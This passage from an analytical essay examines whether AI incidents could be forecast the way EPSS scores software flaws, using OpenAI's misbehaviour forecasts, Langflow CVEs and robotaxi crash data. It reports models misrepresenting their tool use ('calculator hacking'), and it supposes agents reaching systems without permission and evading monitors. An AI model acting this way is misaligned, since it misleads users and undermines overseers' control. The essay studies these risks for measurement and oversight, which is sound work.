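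The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is rare in this field. But the forecasts included a change the researchers made to their method after GPT-5.4's release, so they weren't all strictly made in advance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several models. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

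The researchers also compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would match the previous model's. The published test of EPSS version 3 includes no comparison of this kind. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between models, so assuming no change was hard to beat.

Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. This is encouraging because developers most need warning of large changes. However, developers can't identify those categories until after release, so they can't know in advance which forecast to trust. The simulation was clearly better than OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among categories with large changes, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the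 usual tests.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates still didn't match the real ones. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked were a smaller problem, though they could matter more if a new model attracts new uses.

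Outsiders, such as auditors, can try the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but they would need the AI company's records to check their forecasts. OpenAI tested the WildChat version on five of its models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data.

Simulation is harder when a model takes actions, because replaying them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. When the imitating model had enough information about the original task, a model asked to pick out the real version did no better than chance. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

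OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in ten million messages would occur 100 times daily, but a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss it. Jones and colleagues' method is meant for such rare failures, but its errors are far larger.

### From failures to losses

A quantitative risk model turns a failure rate into an expected loss by multiplying several estimates:

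$$\text{expected loss} = \text{uses} \times P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{average loss}$$

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) covers the first two terms. It estimates the probability of failure by sending a model the same prompts many times, then multiplies that probability by the expected number of queries. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The narrowest definition includes only harmful replies, a wider one adds any reply that should have been a refusal, and the widest also includes gibberish.

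An estimate of expected loss has to use the same definition of failure for the number of failures and for the chance that a failure causes harm. Suppose a service handles 10 million queries a month and gives a harmful reply to one in 100,000, which makes 100 failures. If one failure in 50 harms someone's interests, at an average cost of $20,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a month. If the widest definition of failure raises the count to 1,000 and the one-in-50 estimate stays the same, the expected loss rises to $400,000, although the service is no more dangerous.

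Model tests can supply the failure rate, and company logs can supply the number of uses. The chance that a failure leads to harm is much harder to find, because finding it requires knowing what users did after reading the reply. Without records of that, a modeller has to ask experts or borrow figures from related fields, so the result can look precise even though it rests mainly on judgement.

Insurers face the same problem when they price AI risk. They usually use past policies to estimate the frequency and size of claims, then add their costs and a margin. A new kind of cover has few past claims, so its first prices depend more on judgement, safety assessments and experience with similar cover, such as cyber insurance.

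Outsiders can't infer an insurer's probability estimate from the premium alone. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a year for $1 million of cover, and the insurer expects to spend 60% of that premium on claims. The insurer might believe there is a 0.6% chance of a $1 million claim, a 6% chance of a $100,000 claim, or some mixture. Insurers generally keep their estimates and claims data private, so outsiders usually can't check the estimates.

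Insurers have a great advantage over incident databases because they list their policies before the outcomes occur, and so know which customers made no claim. But the outcomes may not be independent. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer expects ten claims a year. If they all rely on one AI model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer could instead have 99 years without a claim and then 1,000 claims in a single year, so many years without claims would be poor evidence that the price was right.

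### How the attempts compare with EPSS

| Forecast | Unit | Window | Label | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS | One CVE | 30 days | A sensor logs an attempted attack | Tests with thousands of attacked flaws in a month |
| AIID totals | One year, or one risk domain in a year | One year | Number of incidents that editors record | Three years, also used to tune the intervals |
| Platforms and panels | One question | Months to decades | A judgement under the question's rules, or an official figure | Two resolved cyberattack questions, both "no" |
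| Jones and colleagues | One behaviour in a set of queries | A number of queries, with no dates | The highest elicitation probability in a larger set | Many simulated deployments |
| Williams and colleagues | One kind of misbehaviour in one model | A period after release | Another model's grading of replies | 20 forecasts fixed before the outcomes were checked, and 40 made in hindsight |
| Insurance prices | One policy | Usually one year | A paid claim | Mostly private |

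Williams and colleagues come closest to EPSS's method. They forecast many rates at once, measure every outcome in the same way and publish their failures. OpenAI could build a track record by repeating this for each new model, since its logs contain both the outcomes and the exposure.

But the outcome being forecast is misbehaviour, most of which harms nobody. A model that uses its browser as a calculator and calls it a search has misled the user, but that alone would rarely qualify for AIID. Conversely, a scammer could use an ordinary reply to defraud someone, and the grader would mark it as harmless. None of these published forecasts gives each of many deployed AI systems its own probability of causing a recorded harm, which an equivalent of EPSS would have to do.

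## Which AI incidents could be scored, and which could not?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 AI systems a 1% chance of a recorded incident in the next month. If the forecast is right, about 10 of them will have one. But seeing exactly 10 would only weakly confirm the forecast, because that result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8% (the 95% confidence interval).

Precision depends mainly on the number of incidents, not the number of systems. When events are rare and independent, the margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about

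$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of events. Fixing a rate to within a tenth therefore takes (1.96 / 0.1)², or about 384 events. At 1% a month, that means 38,400 system-months, or 1,000 systems watched for over three years.

| Margin of error | Events needed | System-months at 1% a month | System-months at 0.1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rate | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| A quarter of the rate | 61 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
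| A tenth of the rate | 384 | 38,400 | 384,000 |

These figures are for a single probability. A calibration check compares several groups, such as systems given probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20%, and each group needs its own events. Incidents with a shared cause also provide less evidence than independent ones. If every fault in a widely used model causes four incidents at once, the forecaster needs four times as many incidents.

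EPSS easily meets this standard. Almost 8,000 CVEs had exploitation activity in December 2022, about 20 times the 384 needed. AIID has between 215 and 233 incidents dated 2024, depending on who counts. Even with a complete list of the world's AI systems, a year of these records would give one overall rate a margin of error of about 13%. The rate for misinformation, with 40 incidents, would have a margin of 31%. A score for AI incidents in general is therefore not feasible for now, but some narrower fields have many more events.

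| Candidate | Unit | Exposure | Label | Time to record 384 events | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software with CVEs | One CVE | Vulnerable machines online | A sensor logs an attempted attack | 8 to 12 months, at EPSS's usual base rates | Security companies |
| Driverless vehicles | One company's fleet in one city | Miles driven | A crash that the law requires companies to report | About 4.5 months, at the 2025 pace | Regulators |
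| AI medical devices | One authorised device | AI-assisted decisions | A report of injury or malfunction | Over three years, if 1% of 1,000 devices had a report each month | The FDA has the reports, hospitals the usage |
| Misuse and prompt injection | One kind of misuse on one service | Messages | A grader flags a message | Minutes to days | The developer |

### AI software that already has scores

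EPSS already covers flaws in AI software, so they don't need a new model. Expel tracks over 1,250 CVEs in the products of 50 AI vendors. If attackers try to exploit between 2.5% and 4% of these in a month, as in the tests of EPSS, sensors would log activity against 31 to 50 of them. Collecting 384 events would take 8 to 12 months, and longer in practice because many of the same flaws would recur each month.

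Expel reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the CVEs, but this evidence is unsuitable as a label. It includes demonstration code and EPSS scores, so testing EPSS against it would partly test EPSS against itself. Nine of the ten products in Expel's table also have exactly three exploited CVEs, the number Expel profiles for each of them.

The record of attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, is cleaner. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have used, 11 of which VulnCheck added to its list in 2026. Six are also in CISA's catalogue, and Expel gives later EPSS scores for those six.

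| Flaw | VulnCheck listed it | CISA listed it | Days between | Later EPSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 | 100% |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 | 99.8% |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 | 84% |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 | 29% |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 | 56% |
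| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 | 17% |

Most of the scores are high, but they date from after CISA listed the flaws, and the flaws listed earliest have the highest scores. Nucleus Security found that the scores of all 22 flaws in its sample jumped two days after CISA listed them. Barracuda checked 740 listings and found that EPSS was ahead of CISA only 17% to 24% of the time, depending on the period. A fair test of the Langflow forecasts would use the archived scores from before the first known attack.

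EPSS could not have scored CVE-2026-33017 before attackers began exploiting it, because EPSS scores only published CVEs. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt on its honeypots on 18 March, a day after the flaw became public. An attacker stole sensitive data about five hours later. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the CVE entry to 20 March.

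The flaw's score was still about 25% in early June, more than two months after CISA confirmed the attacks. Two weeks later it was 98%, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. EPSS version 5 came into use that month, which probably explains the jump. Anyone checking calibration on AI software would have to test each EPSS version separately.

Other AI tools have been attacked too early for a forecast. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes AI agents taking control of machines through MONAI Label, which helps people annotate medical scans. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, and often before the flaw has a CVE number. EPSS has a better chance of forecasting attacks on flaws that attackers start using later. These may include some of the flaws in eSecurity Planet's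 *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). One of the seven is in LiteLLM, which passes requests from other software to AI models.

The date of a label can be wrong even when the attack is well documented. An attacker broke into one of VulnCheck's decoys on 20 May using CVE-2026-5027, but VulnCheck didn't list the flaw until 8 June, the day its engineers investigated. A tester who used the listing date would count a forecast of exploitation between 1 and 30 May as a false alarm. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that the official assessment of that flaw changed from no exploitation to active exploitation on the day CISA listed it, over three weeks after VulnCheck listed it.

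The sensors probably detect attacks on some AI products much better than on others. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* notes that the low-scoring flaws in CISA's catalogue are more likely to need local access to a machine. Langflow's users often put it on the open internet, where sensors can detect attacks. A coding assistant runs on its user's own computer, so a low score for one of its flaws is less reassuring.

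Even a well-calibrated score for AI software would cover only part of what people mean by AI incidents. Reiter and colleagues watched one attacker steal passwords and another use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Both are ordinary computer crimes in which the target was an AI tool.

### Medical devices and private logs

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices has over a thousand entries, about as many as the 1,000 systems in the opening example. If 1% of them had a reported injury or malfunction attributed to the AI each month, the FDA would need more than three years of reports to estimate the average rate to within a tenth of its true value. The actual share could easily be lower, because when software misses a tumour, the error may not be discovered for months, and the hospital may attribute it to the radiologist.

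Exposure data are also missing. Santoro notes that most hospital record systems don't flag decisions that AI has influenced, and that no major regulator has a method for turning reports into rates. Some of the features could disappear too, because a proposed US rule would drop the "model cards" that describe predictive software in health records. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide harm to one group. But ten groups would need 3,840 events, which would take 32 years to collect at ten reports a month. A group of hospitals could collect them much sooner by logging every AI-assisted decision and reviewing a random sample of the outcomes.

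AI developers have the opposite problem, because cases can accumulate quickly. On a service with a billion messages a day, misbehaviour in 10 of every 100,000 messages would produce 384 cases in under six minutes. A failure that happens once in ten million messages would produce that many in about four days.

The grader, the program that decides which messages count, limits these forecasts. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a prompt injection, and the grader catches every injection but also flags one harmless message in 1,000. Among ten million messages, it will flag 1,000 real attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages. The measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate, even though its confidence interval will be very narrow. To correct the rate, people would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages.

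Outsiders can't do this from public records. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that used AIID and a MITRE collection to document 89 real-world attack scenarios against machine-learning systems. That is less than a quarter of 384, even before the scenarios are divided by product or type of attack. A developer could instead give an auditor its forecasts before each month starts and let the auditor regrade a sample afterwards. The forecasts would predict attempted misuse, much as EPSS predicts attempted attacks, but not how many people were harmed.

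### Why driverless vehicles come first

California and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, require driverless-vehicle companies to report crashes. US regulatory records for 2025 contain 1,021 crashes, or about 85 a month. AIID, which is based on news reports, has far fewer. Abraham and colleagues found 75 driverless-vehicle incidents in it over 128 months, with none in 57% of those months.

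A crash is also a harm, or close to one, whereas a flagged message or an attempted hack may hurt nobody. The main weakness is that the national mileage is partly estimated. There are also few large companies, so one company's bad year can dominate the results. Even so, no other candidate combines a known list of operators, a sensible measure of exposure and a legal duty to report.

### A robotaxi crash score, step by step

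Mengesha and colleagues' template for monitoring questions helps define the event. For a robotaxi score, the question could be, "How many reportable crashes will one company's fleet have next month in the miles it drives in one city without a human driver?"

On the last day of each month, the regulator would publish a list of the fleets permitted to operate the next month and the miles each plans to drive. Fleets would stay on the list even if they never crashed.

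The label is the number of crashes that happened during the month, as recorded in the regulator's file 60 days after the month ends. The delay gives late reports time to arrive, and the fixed date stops later edits from changing the result.

The forecaster's features would include only facts from before the month began, such as the fleet's past crashes and mileage, the city, the share of driving done at night and the date of the last software update.

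**The model.** A new fleet has too few crashes to give a reliable rate of its own, so a simple model would blend its record with the average:

$$\lambda = \frac{C + rM_0}{M + M_0}$$

Here $C$ is the fleet's past crashes, $M$ is its past mileage in millions, $r$ is the average crash rate per million miles, and $M_0$ sets how heavily the average counts. Suppose a fleet had nine crashes in its first million miles, and past data suggest an $M_0$ of 2. With the 2025 average rate of about 5.4 per million, the blended rate is (9 + 10.8) / 3, or 6.6 per million miles. The formula moves the estimate from the fleet's own rate of 9 toward the average because nine crashes leave a margin of error of about 65%.

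Multiplying the rate by the planned mileage $m$ gives the expected number of crashes. If crashes are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda m}$$

| Planned miles next month | Expected crashes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 200,000 | 1.32 | 73% |
| 2 million | 13.2 | Almost 100% |

A yes-or-no forecast is useless for the largest fleet, so the score should include the expected count and a range. For 13.2 expected crashes, the 95% range is 7 to 21. The other features could then raise or lower $\lambda$, provided they improved forecasts for later months.

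To check calibration after a year, the forecaster would sort the monthly forecasts by predicted crash rate into three groups with equal numbers of expected crashes. At the 2025 pace, each group would have about 340 expected crashes, and random variation would usually move the recorded number by no more than 11%. If the riskiest group had 450 crashes, its forecasts were too low. This check should use the miles the fleets actually drove, so that a forecast of the crash rate isn't marked wrong because a fleet drove more or less than planned. A second check, using planned miles, would test the forecast as users receive it.

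The score would also have to predict better than two simpler forecasts, one using the average rate across all fleets and the other using each fleet's own rate from the previous year. If it didn't give the recorded counts a higher probability than these did, its extra features would not improve the forecast. Crashes that share a software fault would make the counts vary more than the formula assumes, so the forecaster should widen the predicted ranges if too many counts fall outside them.

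This score would forecast reported crashes, whoever was at fault. A robotaxi that another driver hits at a red light would count the same as one that hits a pedestrian. Counting only crashes with injuries would make the label more meaningful but slow data collection. If one crash in ten injured somebody, collecting 384 of them would take nearly four years.

### Disasters without precedent

EPSS can score a flaw on the day it gets a CVE entry because thousands of older flaws share its vendor, type of weakness or kind of exploit code, and some of those have been attacked. An AI disaster that has never happened offers no such examples. Its absence so far is also weak evidence that it is unlikely. Five years without an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual probability as high as 45%.

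Nuclear engineers have a partial answer to this problem. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors, which are failures at a plant that could have been steps towards an accident. For each one, engineers take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed and let the reactor core be damaged. A rough accident rate is then

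$$\text{accident rate} \approx \frac{\sum_i P(\text{accident} \mid \text{precursor}_i)}{\text{reactor-years}}$$

For example, if 1,000 reactor-years produced 30 precursors, each with a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the estimate would be 3 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, even though no accident had happened. The method works because engineers know which pumps, valves and generators keep a fault from becoming an accident, and test them often enough to know how frequently they fail.

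Aviation uses near misses in two ways. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. These reports are good for discovering new dangers, but they can't give rates because reporting is voluntary. Airlines also analyse flight recorder data to find events such as unstable landing approaches. The recording is automatic and covers uneventful flights too, so the data can give a rate per flight.

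EPSS already counts failed attacks, which are a kind of near miss. The same approach should work for robotaxis, because sudden braking and remote interventions are far more common than crashes, and a forecaster can check how often they lead to a crash.

Scoring works much less well for an AI agent that might cause a disaster. Suppose a company's agents make 200 attempts a year to reach systems they have no permission to use, and tests show that the monitoring software misses one attempt in 100. Two attempts a year should get through. Nobody has measured the chance that such an attempt ends in disaster, which might be one in 100 or one in a million, so the estimated yearly risk is anywhere from 2% to 0.0002%. The safeguards may also fail together, since a model that can evade one monitor may well evade another built in the same way.

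Forecasting the rate of attempts would still be useful, because a sudden rise is a warning whatever the final probability is. But AIID and the EU's reporting rules would leave out many of these attempts.

A forecaster could also predict broader changes. Abraham and colleagues designed their model to estimate the chance that a type of harm will move from one phase to another. In an invented example, a rare type of harm has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. These forecasts need fewer incidents, but they are hard to check. If experts made one forecast each year for each of the 24 risk subdomains in MIT's classification, they would have only 24 annual results, and many of those would depend on the experts' own judgement.

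### Models that change before the results arrive

A CVE describes the same flaw for as long as anyone runs the affected software, and each EPSS forecast resolves after 30 days. An AI developer, however, may replace a model after a few months. If a model's deployments produce ten incidents a month and the developer replaces it after four months, the 40 incidents give an estimate of its incident rate with a 31% margin of error, and by then the model is no longer in use.

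Retraining keeps EPSS up to date, but this only partly carries over to AI because a model may be replaced before enough new outcomes are recorded. A forecaster can instead keep scoring the service and assume that a new model resembles the old one until the records suggest otherwise. In the robotaxi formula, for example, miles and crashes under the previous software could count for half. The fleet's nine crashes would become 4.5 and its million miles half a million, which would move its estimated rate from 6.6 to 6.1 crashes per million miles, closer to the average.

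This is sensible for a minor update. It is least reliable when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as make payments on a user's behalf, which is also when people most want a forecast. Robotaxis are easier in this respect because the streets and other drivers stay much the same when the software changes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a regulator receives a list of 100 AI systems, each with a correctly estimated 20% chance of an incident. It picks 50 at random and orders repairs that remove 80% of the risk. There should then be ten incidents among the unrepaired systems and two among the repaired ones. The total of 12 instead of 20 makes the forecast look too high, although it was correct and led to repairs that prevented incidents.

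If the developers retrained the score on these results, it would be too low for such systems. The regulator would inspect fewer of them, and the incidents would return. Recording the date of every repair would help, because the forecaster could then test the score on the 50 unrepaired systems, where ten incidents match the 20% forecast. But a real regulator would probably repair the most worrying systems first, so the rest would be safer than forecast.

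EPSS largely avoids this because it forecasts attempts anywhere in the world. When one company fixes a flaw, attackers keep trying it elsewhere, and even an attempt on the repaired machine can count. An AI system often has a single owner who can repair or withdraw it everywhere at once, so scores for AI incidents would mostly lack this protection. Attackers can also respond to scores. Nucleus Security suggests that some may prefer flaws with low scores because defenders are slower to fix them, but it offers no evidence that this happens.

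Measuring exposure solves part of the problem. If a city suspends a robotaxi fleet, the fleet drives no miles and the formula predicts no crashes, so the suspension doesn't count against the forecast. But a software repair that makes each mile safer would still count against it, because the formula would predict more crashes than the repaired fleet is likely to have.

Publishing a score could also increase the number of recorded incidents. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". If journalists paid the same attention to an official risk score, they would look harder at high-scoring systems and find more incidents there. A score that used news reports as its labels would then seem more accurate than it was.

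### Companies that report on themselves

A software maker can't improve its EPSS scores by not reporting attacks, because other companies own the sensors that detect them. An AI company whose score depended on its own reports would have a reason to report fewer incidents. If it went from reporting 80% of its incidents to 40%, its measured incident rate would halve with no change in safety.

Car crashes are hard to hide, since the other driver, the police and an insurer may all have records. Serious crashes are harder to hide than scrapes, so regulators can look for underreporting by comparing the two. Suppose a fleet reports 90 minor crashes and 10 with injuries one year, then 45 minor crashes and 10 with injuries the next, over the same mileage. Its total fell by 45%, but the unchanged number of crashes with injuries suggests that it may have stopped reporting some minor ones. The regulator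 could then compare the fleet's reports with insurance claims.

Usually no one outside a chatbot company sees what its logs record. Insurance claims might have provided an outside check, but Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, they will have fewer claims to compare with the companies' reports.

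Aviation encourages honest reporting by protecting the people who report. NASA removes names from the reports it receives, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. That protection conflicts with publishing a score for each company. Pooling confidential reports and publishing a score for each type of system would preserve more of the protection, but a buyer couldn't use the score to choose between two products. The alternative is to require reporting by law and check it with random audits, but few such requirements exist. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. The EU AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

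### Likelihood without severity

Like EPSS, an AI incident score could leave severity to other measures. Damage is harder to forecast than the number of incidents, because a few events can account for most of the damage.

If robotaxis had 1,000 crashes in a year, of which 990 cost $10,000 each and 10 cost $5 million each, the ten worst would account for 83% of the total cost. A forecaster would know the overall crash rate to within about 6%, but the rate of the worst crashes only to within about 62%. Separate forecasts for minor damage, injuries and deaths would show this difference in precision. The forecasts for deaths would have to pool data from many fleets over several years, and by then much of the software behind the early records would be out of use.
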